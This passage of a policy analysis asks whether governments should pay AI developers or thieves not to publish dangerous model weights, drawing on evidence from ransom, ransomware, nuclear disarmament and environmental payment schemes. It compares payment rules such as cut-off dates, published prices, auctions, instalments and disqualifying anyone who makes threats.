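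Between 2001 and 2013, terrorists' success in winning concessions encouraged an estimated 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the estimate was 26% to 57%.

The countries differed less in practice than their policies suggest. Kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of the American cases after 2001, perhaps often from families or other governments, and in 23.8% of cases involving the ten dealmaking countries. It is also hard to tell whether concessions lead to more kidnappings, because a well-organised group with a safe place to hold hostages is likely to win more concessions and take more hostages even if neither causes the other.

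Other researchers found no such effect. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a review for the RAND Corporation, counted 356 Americans in a database of terrorist kidnappings from 1970 to 2016, compared with 149 cases involving Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans. The two countries that refuse concessions most firmly had the most victims, though there may also be more Americans and Britons in dangerous places.

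Jenkins also describes two studies whose findings conflict with those of Brandt and colleagues. Loertscher and Milton of West Point saw no clear rise in kidnappings of French citizens, despite frequent reports that France paid. A New America study of 1,185 Western hostages taken between 2001 and 2016 found that citizens of countries that made concessions were not kidnapped at disproportionate rates. It also found that jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union but only one in four Americans.

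### Why the kidnapping studies disagree

The studies' findings differ partly because they make different comparisons. Brandt and colleagues test whether kidnappings rise after terrorists win concessions, whereas the other two studies mainly compare how often citizens of different countries are kidnapped. Suppose a French ransom funds three more abductions, and the kidnappers take whichever foreigners they meet, say a French engineer, an American journalist and an Italian aid worker. The payment has caused three kidnappings, but comparing the victims' nationalities won't show that France's policy led to them. Loertscher and Milton think many kidnappings are opportunistic in this way.

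If so, the government that pays suffers only part of the harm from the additional kidnappings it encourages. The same could happen with model weights. One country's payment might encourage a thief to threaten another country, and the first country's officials would see no reason to regret paying.

The data are also poor. The database records an average of about eight kidnapped Americans a year, so a few incidents can change a trend. Governments deny paying ransoms, which makes it hard to know which kidnappings ended in payment. Terrorists who want publicity or revenge may also take hostages whether or not anyone pays.

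Jenkins finds the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusing prevents it, but admits to being "on soft ground". In Brazil, guerrillas exchanged the American ambassador for 15 prisoners in 1969. They got 40 prisoners for the German ambassador in June 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom they kidnapped that December. In Argentina, the government refused to deal, so guerrillas turned to companies, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government made no concessions.

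By the mid-1970s kidnappings had fallen in all three countries, mainly because governments had destroyed the groups responsible, often brutally. Jenkins considers the fate of the kidnappers more important than the policy on ransoms. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, yet such kidnappings are uncommon there because the police usually catch the kidnappers.

A company that threatened to publish its weights would be easy to identify, so the American domestic experience may be more relevant. An anonymous thief in a country that doesn't extradite would be more like a kidnapper in a war zone.

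### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs often steal files as well as locking them, and threaten to publish them if the victim doesn't pay. This resembles a threat to release model weights more closely than kidnapping does, because publication can't be undone and the victim can't verify that the gang has deleted its copies.

The number of attacks that ransomware gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025, even though the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28%, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The article uses figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Payments totaled about $820 million, or perhaps $900 million once Chainalysis has traced the rest, compared with $892 million in 2024. Gangs therefore earned between a third and two fifths less per claimed attack.

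Claimed attacks can rise as payments fall even if payment drives extortion. Gangs typically advertise victims who haven't paid, so a fall in payments can increase the number of claimed attacks without any increase in real ones. With 1,000 attacks, gangs would have 360 unpaid victims to advertise at a payment rate of 64% and 720 at 28%.

Attacks also became cheaper. TodayOnChain, a news summary site, reports that the average price of access to a hacked organisation fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports a median ransom payment of nearly $60,000 in 2025, more than four times the previous year's. A gang that paid $439 for access to each victim and had no other costs would break even if fewer than one victim in a hundred paid that median.

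New gangs can grow quickly under these conditions. The Gentlemen, which later claimed to have hacked Nvidia, went from 40 claimed victims to 166 in one quarter, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026).

Estimates of how many victims pay differ widely. Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, found that 23% paid in the third quarter of 2025, and 19% when the gang had stolen data without locking it (TechRadar, *The end of ransomware?*). Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the share of its clients who paid reached a new low in the second quarter of 2026. But in the survey behind Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of organisations whose data had been locked said they paid, close to the average for the past four years. Victims who hire a specialist may be more willing to refuse,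 and Sophos' figure excludes victims who only had data stolen.

The low rate for stolen data suggests that victims have learned to doubt extortionists' promises. SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* reports Coveware's conclusion that paying to stop stolen data from spreading has "de minimis to zero utility". A government that is offered the only copy of a stolen model should be at least as sceptical.

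### Two states that banned ransom payments

North Carolina and Florida forbid public bodies from paying ransoms, which allows a rough test of whether refusing in advance reduces attacks. StateScoop reports that North Carolina's ban covers the whole public sector, including schools and the state university, while Florida's excludes educational institutions. Comparitech's *Ransomware attacks on US government organizations have cost over $1.09 billion* counts the known attacks on government bodies.

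| Year | North Carolina | Florida | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | 8 | 118 |
| 2020 | 3 | 7 | 93 |
| 2021 | 1 | 2 | 59 |
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| 2023 | 2 | 5 | 83 |
| 2024 | 2 | 8 | 88 |

Comparitech dates both bans to 2021 and concludes that they had little effect, but Florida's ban took effect in July 2022. Most of the fall in attacks there came before the ban, and attacks rose after it. Florida's share of national attacks was 7.1% in 2019 and 2020 and 7.6% in 2023 and 2024, so its ban made no visible difference.

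North Carolina's share fell from 4.3% to 2.3%, but the drop could be due to chance. If its share had not changed, the state would have expected about seven attacks in 2023 and 2024, and four or fewer would occur by chance about one time in seven. The bans may also have failed to deter gangs because the gangs didn't know about them. Comparitech suspects that attackers choose victims with weak security and don't check whether the law lets them pay.

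Stolen files can also be valuable without a ransom. In July 2024 a gang attacked Florida's health department and, when it was not paid, published 100 gigabytes of data affecting nearly 730,000 people. Payment bans would probably deter threats over model weights better than attacks like this one, because few people could steal a leading model and those who could would carefully study who was likely to pay.

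### Did other states start nuclear programmes to be bought out?

If other governments had concluded from the 1994 agreement with North Korea that a nuclear programme was a good way to earn money, we would expect some of them to have started one and then offered to stop. The public record contains few possible cases of this.

| State | Nuclear activity after 1994 | Did it try to sell restraint? |
|---|---|---|
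| Libya | Revived an old programme in 1995 | Yes, in 2003 |
| Syria | Secretly built what inspectors judged was very likely a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 | No, it denied having one |
| Iran | Expanded secret work begun in the 1980s | Yes, after outsiders exposed it in 2002 |
| Myanmar | Faced suspicions in the 2000s that nobody confirmed | No |

Only Syria appears to have begun a new programme, and it never asked for anything in return for stopping. A government that wants to be paid to stop has to reveal its programme eventually, but Syria, Libya and Iran all hid theirs. They may have hoped to bargain later from a stronger position, as Bas and Coe's theory would predict, but a simpler explanation is that they wanted a bomb.

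No state is publicly known to have started a nuclear weapons programme since the 2015 deal with Iran, but two governments used the possibility as leverage. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would build a bomb if Iran did, and Saudi negotiators sought American acceptance of uranium enrichment. In January 2023 South Korea's president said the country might need its own nuclear weapons. Three months later the United States gave South Korea a larger role in consultations about American nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its promise not to build a bomb. Both countries had dangerous neighbours, so they had reason to raise the subject even if Iran had never received sanctions relief.

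### Ukraine's inherited warheads

Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. It had declared in 1990 that it would not keep nuclear weapons, and in May 1992 it promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Russia held the launch codes, and Ukraine feared giving up its only leverage over a much stronger neighbour. In November 1993 its parliament attached conditions to disarmament, including compensation and security guarantees.

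Ukraine got much of what it asked for. In January 1994 Russia promised fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in exchange for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States promised at least $175 million for dismantling and soon doubled that amount. That December Russia, Britain and the United States gave assurances that they would respect Ukraine's borders. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

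Holding out therefore seems to have improved the terms. But Ukraine had a reasonable claim to the uranium, so the fuel it received was closer to compensation than to rent. Ukraine also can't have been copying North Korea, which signed its agreement nine months after Ukraine's main deal.

The January statement also promised Belarus and Kazakhstan compensation for their uranium, although they had bargained less aggressively. The extra cost was limited because no other country could inherit Soviet warheads and claim the same compensation.

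Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. A government watching Ukraine in 1994 might have concluded that a country can gain by being reluctant to disarm. By 2022, it might have concluded instead that no payment is worth disarming for.

### Libya's decision in 2003

Libya's timing fits imitation better. It revived its nuclear programme in 1995, the year after the Agreed Framework, and began buying centrifuges from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network. In March 2003 it approached Britain to discuss giving up its unconventional weapons. That December it announced that it would give them up, and over the next three years the United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya and restored full diplomatic relations.

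But Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had been seeking a bomb since the 1970s, long before North Korea was paid for anything. Libya kept the purchases secret until the talks. Its motives for disarming are also disputed. Libya made its approach as the United States was about to invade Iraq, and in October 2003 Western governments seized a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya. Years of sanctions had damaged the economy, and Libya had already tried to improve relations by settling claims over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland.

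Libya later did something closer to extortion. In November 2009, after surrendering nearly everything else, it bargained again with its last highly enriched uranium by holding up the flight due to take it to Russia. The casks sat at a lightly guarded site while Gaddafi's son complained to the American ambassador that Libya had not received the rewards it expected. The uranium left a month later.

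In 2011 NATO aircraft supported a rebellion in which Gaddafi was killed. North Korea said Libya had been tricked into disarming. Gaddafi's death probably did more to discourage other governments from copying Libya than sanctions relief did to encourage them.

### How much can so few cases show?

One new programme after 1994 is too few to show much about the effect of paying. Suppose that one new programme would be expected over the next twenty years without the Agreed Framework, and two with it. If programmes start at random, the chance of seeing exactly one is 37% in the first case and 27% in the second. Seeing one is therefore only weak evidence that the agreement had no effect rather than doubling the expected number.

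Other changes at the same time could have hidden a moderate increase in the number of governments tempted by a buyout. The end of the Cold War removed some countries' reasons to want a bomb, inspections became stricter after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, and members made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995. North Korea's deal was also less attractive to copy than its text suggested, because the oil came late and the reactors were not finished.

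The lack of imitators is evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that one payment quickly produces many claimants. But it may be due more to the cost of a nuclear programme than to how governments respond to payments.

### How easily could a newcomer enter?

The cases differ greatly in what a newcomer needed before it could demand money.

| Setting | What a newcomer needed | What happened |
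|---|---|---|
| Soviet warheads | To have inherited them | No newcomers were possible |
| CDM waste gas | A plant old enough to qualify | Rules kept newcomers out, but existing plants raised their limits |
| Nuclear programmes | Years of work and a willingness to risk sanctions or attack | Few newcomers, and no clear imitators |
| Kidnapping | A few armed people and a place to hide | Repeated kidnappings where police were weak |
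| Ransomware | Hacking tools and as little as $439 for access | Many newcomers, even as fewer victims paid |

Newcomers were most common where entry was easy and punishment unlikely. But chemical plants and criminal gangs differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of ease of entry.

Threats to release weights would come from several points on this scale. A new developer needs chips, experienced staff and hundreds of millions of dollars to train a leading model, so it is closer to a nuclear programme than to a ransomware gang. But it could finish much sooner, and it would look like any other AI company until it made a threat. Existing developers resemble the chemical plants because they are already in the business and could start adjusting their release plans on the day a fund is announced.

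Thieves are closer to the ransomware end. Stealing a leading model's weights is far harder than buying access to a town council's network, but the possible payment is thousands of times larger. If paying someone to withhold weights attracted imitators, thieves would probably appear before new developers, because they wouldn't have to train anything.

The cheapest way to extort a payment would be to download an open model, fine-tune it on dangerous material and threaten to publish the result. Almost anyone with some technical skill and rented chips could try this. If one person can make such a model cheaply, so can others, and a government that paid to keep one version private would soon face a threat to publish another.

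## Which payment rules limit extortion?

In the running example, a negotiated deal costs the government $1.1 billion, but the developer gives up only $200 million by keeping its weights private. Such a generous deal also attracts newcomers, who can spend $300 million on a threatening model in the hope of a similar payment. The government can change these figures by deciding in advance who may apply, how it sets the price and what form the payment takes. Other payers have tried many such rules with landowners, power companies and chemical factories, with mixed results.

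### Eligibility fixed at a past date

The simplest way to deter people from training dangerous models for the payout is to pay only for models that existed before the fund became known. Anyone who trains one later cannot be paid, so spending $300 million to do so for the payout makes no sense. The scheme that paid chemical plants to destroy HFC-23 used the same rule to exclude new plants.

The Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries give up chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol, has a similar rule. According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025), factories can get money to stop using HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate, only for capacity that existed before 2020 or 2024, depending on the country. But governments agreed on these dates in 2016, so owners had at least three years to install extra equipment. A cut-off date works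 better if it has already passed when the government announces it.

A claimant could disguise a new model as an old one, perhaps by fine-tuning an eligible model on dangerous data after the fund opens. Training logs and bills for computing power would help expose this. A newcomer could also buy a struggling company that owns an eligible model.

The rule also excludes latecomers who didn't build their models to get paid. A developer that has never heard of the fund might finish training after the date and gain $400 million by publishing. The government can't pay it not to publish, and so suffers $2 billion of harm. Because AI models improve so quickly, a date in January could exclude most of the dangerous ones by December. The government would then want to move the date, and newcomers would anticipate this. If the payment were $1.1 billion, they would build a model if they thought they had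 more than about a 27% chance of being let in.

### The same benefit for everyone who meets a standard

The government could instead reward every developer that keeps dangerous weights private and passes a security inspection. Developers would then gain nothing by threatening to publish them, and careful developers would have no reason to look reckless.

Mongabay's *Brazil launches fund tying forest cash to steep deforestation penalties* (2025) describes Brazil's Tropical Forest Forever Facility, which applies this idea to forests. Dialogue Earth's *What is the Tropical Forest Forever Fund and will it work?* explains that an older scheme, REDD+, pays countries for reducing deforestation, so a country that reached zero would stop earning money. The new fund instead pays $4 a year for each hectare of forest still standing and deducts $400 or more for each hectare cleared, according to the UN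 Decade on Ecosystem Restoration. A country with 10 million hectares that cleared 20,000 of them would get $32 million instead of $40 million.

Carbon Brief's *COP30* reports that countries qualify for the forest fund only if they have cleared no more than 0.5% of their forest a year, averaged over three years. The UN Decade on Ecosystem Restoration calculated that only 20 of 74 countries would qualify at current rates. A forest fund can do some good with 20 countries, but a standard for AI developers would do much less if the most reckless developer ignored it, because a single release is enough to cause the harm.

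Paying everyone is also expensive. If the government paid $200 million to each developer that qualified, ten developers would use up the whole $2 billion it hopes to save, even if only one of them had ever meant to publish its weights. *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets* (Aspelund and Russo, 2024) estimates that subsidising all conserved farmland in the United States would cost more than 40 times the budget of the country's main land conservation programme. Costa Rica pays a flat rate for forest, and much of the land covered is too steep, remote or infertile to be worth clearing, according to *Using Economic Forces to Conserve Nature* (Reid, Bruner and Malky, 2015).

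A developer could collect the standard benefit and then demand more. It could also split into two companies and collect twice, unless the inspectors checked who owned them.

### A published price

Much of the rent in the running example comes from bargaining, which the government could avoid by publishing a price and refusing to negotiate. If the price is $200 million, a newcomer with a 50% chance of payment would spend $300 million for an expected return of $100 million. A published rule makes payment more predictable than private negotiations do, but even a newcomer certain of being paid would lose $100 million.

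A fixed price also removes the reward for making a model more dangerous, because the payment no longer rises with the potential harm.

A formula that reimburses each developer for its own lost earnings is riskier than an even split. If a developer signed up customers for an open release, increasing its gain from publishing, its payment would rise by half of that increase under an even split but by all of it under the formula, doubling its incentive to inflate its plans.

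The Multilateral Fund publishes payment caps for whole industries. It pays makers of household refrigerators up to $13.76 for each kilogram of HFCs they give up, and makers of insulating foam up to $9.00. Small firms can get 32% or 40% more, which gives large firms a reason to pose as small ones. The rules for refrigeration and air-conditioning therefore deny the small-firm rate to any company that makes more than 40,000 units a year or belongs even partly to a multinational.

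A low price doesn't keep thieves away. Someone who can copy a model for $5 million and has a 50% chance of being paid still expects $100 million from a $200 million price. To make the theft unprofitable at those odds, the government would have to offer less than $10 million, which no sincere developer would accept.

### How low can the price go?

Developers also differ in how much they would gain by publishing, and those with the most to gain will turn down a low offer. Suppose the government knows only that a developer's gain is equally likely to be $100 million, $200 million, $400 million or $800 million. If the developer turns down the offer, it publishes and causes $2 billion of harm.

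| Published price | Chance that the developer accepts | Average cost to the government, including harm | Newcomer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 25% | $1.525 billion | $50 million |
| $200 million | 50% | $1.1 billion | $100 million |
| $400 million | 75% | $800 million | $200 million |
| $800 million | 100% | $800 million | $400 million |

The two highest prices, $800 million and $400 million, cost the government the same until newcomers respond. At $800 million, a newcomer expects to receive more than the $300 million it must spend, and each one that is bluffing adds an average of $400 million to the government's costs. The government therefore does better at $400 million, although this leaves a one-in-four chance that the weights are released. If newcomers become certain of being paid, $400 million also attracts them, and the government can deter them only by offering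 less than $300 million.

Conservation groups face the same choice. Reid and colleagues compare average conservation funding in the Amazon, about $206 million a year, with a Brazilian soybean harvest worth about $41 billion. They recommend concentrating on land that is profitable enough to be in danger but not so profitable that nobody can afford to protect it.

A government can't as easily ignore the developer with the most to gain. If a developer refuses $400 million and is about to publish, paying it $800 million would save the government $1.2 billion. Other developers can work this out, so each has a reason to refuse the published price and claim that it has the most to gain. Calel doubted that the carbon credit board could credibly refuse to pay, and the same doubt applies here.

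### Independent benchmarks

An outside body could estimate what a release would have been worth, so the government doesn't have to rely on the developer's word. Germany's deals to close its lignite (brown coal) power stations show how much the timing of such an estimate matters.

The European Commission noted that Germany's coal exit law promised fixed sums to two named companies, RWE and LEAG. RWE was to get €2.6 billion. Critics complained that nobody had published a formula for the compensation. The Commission began an investigation in 2021. Germany then revised its calculation of RWE's lost profits to show that the sum was justified, according to NS Energy's *The aid will compensate RWE for the early phase-out of its lignite-fired*. The Commission concluded that the lost profits were "measurably higher" than the payment (DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit*). The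 Commission may well have been right, but an estimate made after the parties had agreed on a price can't have helped to keep the price down.

The government may have paid part of the sum for the companies' promise not to sue, as Lexxion's *The European Commission's Opening Decision in the German Lignite Phase-Out Case* argues. A developer that thought a ban on publishing would be unlawful could likewise ask to be paid for dropping its case, and an estimate of lost sales would not include that payment.

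The final terms for LEAG were better designed. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* explains that the company first receives compensation for the fixed costs of closing early, such as support for its workers. An approved formula will determine its lost profits only when the plants close, and total compensation can't exceed €1.75 billion.

A government paying a developer to withhold model weights could cover security and audits immediately, then settle the rest a year later based on what similar open releases had earned. If a rival had published an equivalent model after three months, the developer would be paid for only three months of restraint. The developer can exaggerate its own forecasts, but it has little control over what happens to other companies.

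A developer could still argue for comparisons that favor it, and there might be few releases to compare. A developer that sincerely wants to publish on principle may have no lost earnings. There is also no benchmark for the value of a state's sovereignty.

### A closed fund

The government could also fix its total spending, for example by setting aside $600 million to divide equally among the claimants it recognises. A newcomer with a 50% chance of recognition would expect $150 million, half of its outlay, because it would have to share the fund with the first holder. The first holder would get $300 million if the newcomer is recognised and $600 million if it isn't, both more than the $200 million it gives up.

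| Rule | First holder receives | Newcomer expects | Newcomer's result after spending $300 million | Thief's result after spending $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated even split | $1.1 billion | $550 million | $250 million gain | $545 million gain |
| Fixed price of $200 million | $200 million | $100 million | $200 million loss | $95 million gain |
| Closed fund of $600 million | $300 million or $600 million | $150 million | $150 million loss | $145 million gain |

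The last column assumes that a thief is as likely to be paid as a newcomer. A closed fund gives the first holder a reason to guard its weights, since anyone who stole them could claim a share of the money.

Capping the government's total spending doesn't limit the danger. With three recognised claimants, each receives $200 million. A fourth reduces this to $150 million, and the first developer would then earn more by publishing. Mongabay reports that Brazil's forest fund also cuts its payment per hectare if it runs short, because it has to pay its investors first. Some countries might then clear a little more forest, but with AI weights, one dissatisfied claimant could make the payments to all the others worthless by publishing.

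A developer could also create extra claimants. If it had one real rival and secretly controlled a third company, it would collect $400 million of the fund instead of $300 million.

### Auctions

In a reverse auction, sellers bid the lowest payment they would accept and the buyer takes the cheapest bids. A seller that exaggerates its costs risks losing to a lower bidder. *Asymmetric Information and Contract Design for Payments for Environmental Services* (Ferraro, 2005) reports simulations in which auctions were 16% to 29% more efficient than offering every landowner the same price.

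Between 2020 and 2023 Germany held seven auctions that paid the owners of hard coal and small lignite plants to stop burning coal. *Coal Phase-Out in Germany* (Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues, 2022) analysed the first four. The maximum allowed bid fell over time, which encouraged owners to settle early.

| Round | Highest bid allowed, per megawatt | Successful bids, per megawatt | Were there enough bids? |
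|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €165,000 | €6,047 to €150,000 | Yes |
| 2 | €155,000 | €0 to €59,000 | Yes |
| 3 | €155,000 | Up to €155,000 | No |
| 4 | €116,000 | €75,000 to €116,000 | Yes |
| 7 | €89,000 | €45,000 to €85,200 | No |

Competition made bids much lower. The average successful bid was €66,259 in the first round but €102,799 in the third, when there were so few bidders that even the most expensive plants won (Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021)). In the last round, owners offered only about half the capacity the government wanted, and every bid succeeded (Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023)). Scott and colleagues think bids were so low in the second round because owners didn't expect a third. A restraint fund might also get lower bids if developers believed it was about to close.

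Each winner received its own bid, so an owner who could close a plant cheaply did best by guessing the highest winning bid and asking for slightly less. Some owners may also have kept loss-making plants open to be paid for closing them. Running such a plant for a year cost roughly €30,000 to €50,000 per megawatt in fixed costs, less than the average payment in the first round. Similarly, a developer with an unprofitable plan to publish model weights could wait for the next auction before dropping it.

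Auctions also tend to choose sellers who would have behaved well anyway. Aspelund and Russo studied the US Conservation Reserve Program, which pays landowners $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion a year to stop farming land. They used satellite images to compare land whose owners narrowly won a contract with land whose owners narrowly lost. Three quarters of the narrow winners would have conserved their land without a contract. Owners who don't plan to farm give up little by promising not to, so they can bid low. For the same reason, a company that sells access to a closed model would win an auction that pays developers not to publish their weights.

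Aspelund and Russo estimate that the programme achieves only 15% of the possible benefit. It could close 41% of the gap by scoring bids on how likely each owner was to farm without a contract, using clues such as soil quality. A similar score for developers would be easier to manipulate, because an owner can't easily change the soil but a developer can change its release record, for example by publishing several harmless models.

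The most serious difficulty with an auction is that the buyer must be able to turn some bidders away. Germany could leave some coal plants running and still cut emissions, but a government that bought restraint from the four cheapest of five developers would leave out the one most eager to publish its weights. If it has to buy from all five, they aren't competing, and each can ask for as much as it likes. Germany had the same problem with its large lignite plants. Two companies dominated the industry, so it negotiated with the owners instead of holding an auction.

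The government could instead collect sealed bids from all five developers and pay nobody if the total exceeded, say, $1.5 billion. Each developer would then risk its own payment by asking for too much. But if the bids exceeded the limit, all five would be free to publish their weights, and the government would be under great pressure to hold another round.

### Menus of contracts

A menu of contracts lets a buyer infer each holder's costs from the contract it chooses. In Ferraro's example, one landowner can keep a plot pristine for $200 and another only for $20,000, but the buyer can't tell them apart. The buyer offers $382 for a pristine plot or $201 for one kept at a tenth of that quality. The low-cost owner makes $182 from the first contract and $181 from the second, so it chooses the first. The high-cost owner can afford only the second. The buyer avoids paying everyone $20,000, but it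 pays the low-cost owner more than its costs and gets poor conservation from the high-cost owner.

Offering a menu of payments works badly for model weights. Suppose a developer of open models loses $200 million by withholding its weights for a year, or $40 million by withholding them for three months. A company with a closed model loses only $20 million or $5 million, mostly from audits. If the government offers $55 million for a year or $40 million for three months, the closed company takes the year and the open developer takes the three months. The government spends only $95 million, but it gets the year-long promise from the company that was never going to publish its weights. No menu can get the open developer to choose the year and the closed company to choose the three months, because any offer good enough to hold the open developer for a year would attract the closed company too.

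Ferraro also knew of no existing farm conservation scheme that used such menus. Designing one requires difficult mathematics and a good idea of how costs vary among sellers.

Whether holders overstate or understate their caution depends on how the contract measures restraint. Kerschbamer and Maderner (2001), in *Optimal Control of Upstream Pollution under Asymmetric Information*, consider a country that pays its upstream neighbour to clean up a river. If the neighbour cares about clean water, it has already made the cheap cuts, so further ones cost it more. It therefore exaggerates how much it cares. An earlier study by Huber and Wirl, about Austria paying Czechoslovakia, found the opposite. Czechoslovakia's pollution was largely left over from decades of central planning, so it was a poor guide to what the country wanted, and the polluter gained by pretending not to care. A developer paid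 to add to its existing safeguards would probably overstate how careful it already is, while one paid not to publish would understate it.

Sheriff (2005), in *Politics, Public Bads, and Private Information*, suggests offsetting the incentives for such lies. Farmers who want income support understate their profits, but farmers who want compensation for polluting less overstate them. A single contract covering both makes either lie less useful. Farmers have even less reason to lie if they have to sign before they know what their crops will sell for.

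A government could combine computing grants for struggling developers with restraint payments in the same way, and ask developers to sign before training ends, when they don't yet know how valuable their models will be. This approach would do nothing about a thief or a rich company that didn't want a grant.

### Benefits that are hard to resell

A working developer might accept payment in a form that is worth much less to a thief, who wants cash. Suppose a year's access to a stronger closed model is worth $250 million to a developer with customers of its own, while a thief who had to resell the access secretly might get $4 million for it. The developer would accept the access because it gives up only $200 million by not releasing its weights. If stealing the weights costs $5 million, the thief would lose $1 million.

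Access given as payment has to be tied to a named customer whose use the supplier can monitor. Chips would be a poor choice because the developer could sell them. Even with API access, the developer could resell queries through a front company or train its own model on the answers. Access would also appeal to a closed-model company that never planned to publish its weights, so it filters out thieves better than it filters out bluffing companies.

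### Instalments that stop after a breach

A developer that receives all its money at once has no further payments to lose by publishing the weights. RWE receives its compensation in instalments until 2030, according to RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023). Countries supported by the Multilateral Fund must report how they used one instalment when they ask for the next.

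Instalments have to be sized and timed so that the money still to come is never less than what the developer could gain by publishing. Suppose that gain falls steadily from $200 million to nothing over a year as rivals catch up. Paying $50 million at the end of each quarter meets this condition. If the government pays at the start of each quarter instead, the developer can take the first $50 million and publish immediately, because publishing is still worth $200 million and only $150 million remains to be paid. Paying at the end of each quarter also fails if the model keeps its value, because after the first payment the developer would again be comparing $150 million with $200 million.

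A contract also has to oblige the government to make the last payment, when it no longer has anything to fear. Payments have to stop as soon as the weights appear, much faster than the snapback of sanctions worked in the Iran deal.

Inspectors can see whether a power station is burning coal, but they can't easily tell whether a developer published its own weights and blamed a thief. The government could stop payment after any leak, regardless of who was responsible, which would give the developer a strong reason to protect the weights. But an honest developer would want compensation for the risk of theft. If it saw a 20% chance that a theft would cost it the whole payment, it would ask for $250 million instead of $200 million.

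### One buyer for the whole coalition

If a release would harm five governments by $400 million each, a developer could ask each government separately for $200 million. It would collect $1 billion for withholding one release, and $800 million of that would be rent. If the governments buy together at a fixed price of $200 million, each pays $40 million. Buying together also avoids the delays that Harstad predicts when each government waits for another to pay.

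In the Multilateral Fund, for example, a committee of 14 countries decides for all donors, although half the seats belong to countries that are eligible for the fund's money. The committee began discussing its rules for paying countries to use fewer HFCs in 2017 and agreed on most of them only in December 2024. If a buyer took that long to set its payment rules for AI models, the model it was worried about would be obsolete before it finished.

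A developer could bypass the joint buyer by making a private offer to the member with the most to lose, or to someone outside the coalition, such as a large bank. The members would have to promise not to make side deals, but each would be tempted to break that promise if it thought a release was close.

### Disqualifying anyone who threatens

The most direct rule is to refuse payment to anyone who threatens to publish. How well this deters threats depends on how much a claimant would lose by being disqualified. A developer that could earn $200 million by publishing loses nothing if it is disqualified from a $200 million payment, so it might as well try a threat first. If the offer is $300 million, disqualification costs it $100 million, and demanding $1.1 billion makes sense only if there is more than an 11% chance that the government will break its own rule. For a company that would never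 publish, the chance has to be above 27%, since it would lose the whole $300 million.

For the rule to work, the price must therefore include some rent, but a low price protects best against newcomers. In this example, any price between $200 million and $300 million includes some rent and is low enough to protect against newcomers.

Claimants would learn to avoid explicit threats. A developer could brief a journalist about its plans, or let a friendly politician do so. It could also convey the threat through its actions alone. Harstad retells the Roman legend of a woman who offered nine books of prophecy to King Tarquinius. When he refused her price, she burned three and asked the same price for the remaining six. He laughed, she burned three more, and he paid the original price for the last three. She never needed to threaten him. A developer could similarly publish a weaker model after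 each refusal and leave the government to infer what might follow.

A strict rule would also discourage honest warnings. A lab that had planned a release for a year might not tell the government, for fear of losing its eligibility for payment. One solution is to require every developer to file its release plans on the same day each year, so that filing doesn't look like a threat. Developers could still exaggerate their plans, and a competitor could try to get a rival disqualified by forging a threat from it.

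### Combining the rules

The government could avoid some conflicts between these rules by treating old and new models differently. It could offer $400 million for models that existed before it announced the fund, $200 million for later ones, and no cash to thieves. In the earlier example, three out of four existing developers would accept. A newcomer that built a model only to collect the payment would lose $100 million even if it was certain to be paid. A newcomer that really intended to publish, and stood to gain up to $200 million by doing so, would still have a reason to hold back.

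The scheme would still pay existing companies that never meant to publish their weights. Paying three of them would cost $1.2 billion, more than the negotiated deal that the rules were supposed to improve on. To screen them out, the government would need a benchmark and would have to accept that it will sometimes reject a developer that then publishes.

| Rule | Paying for restraint that would have happened anyway | Moral hazard | Extortion | How a claimant could get round it |
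|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past cut-off date | Little effect | Keeps newcomers out | Stops demands over new models only | Disguise a new model as an old one |
| Benefits for all who meet a standard | Makes it worse | Removes the reward for looking reckless | Makes threats unnecessary | Take the benefit, then demand more |
| Published price | Little effect | Deters newcomers if the price is low | Limits rent | Refuse and claim higher costs |
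| Independent benchmark | Helps to identify it | Reduces the reward for inflated plans | Limits rent | Choose flattering comparisons |
| Closed fund | Limits the bill | Deters expensive newcomers | Limits the total paid | Create extra claimants |
| Auction | Often makes it worse | Can keep bad plans alive | Limits rent if there are many bidders | Guess the highest winning bid |
| Menu of contracts | Often makes it worse | Little effect | Reduces rent | Choose the short contract, then publish |
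| Benefits that are hard to resell | Little effect | Deters thieves | Less attractive to criminals | Resell through a front company |
| Instalments | Little effect | Discourages cheating after payment | Makes repeat demands riskier | Publish and blame a thief |
| Single buyer | Little effect | Little effect | Prevents multiple payments for one act | Offer a member a private deal |
| Disqualification for threats | Little effect | Little effect | Deters open threats if the price includes some rent | Hint, or act without speaking |

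## Would penalties or a refusal to pay work better?

Even well-designed payments go partly to companies that never planned to publish their weights, and they leave out some that plan to. A government could instead announce that it will never pay, punish anyone who publishes dangerous weights, or spend the money on defences that reduce the harm from a release.

### A promise never to pay

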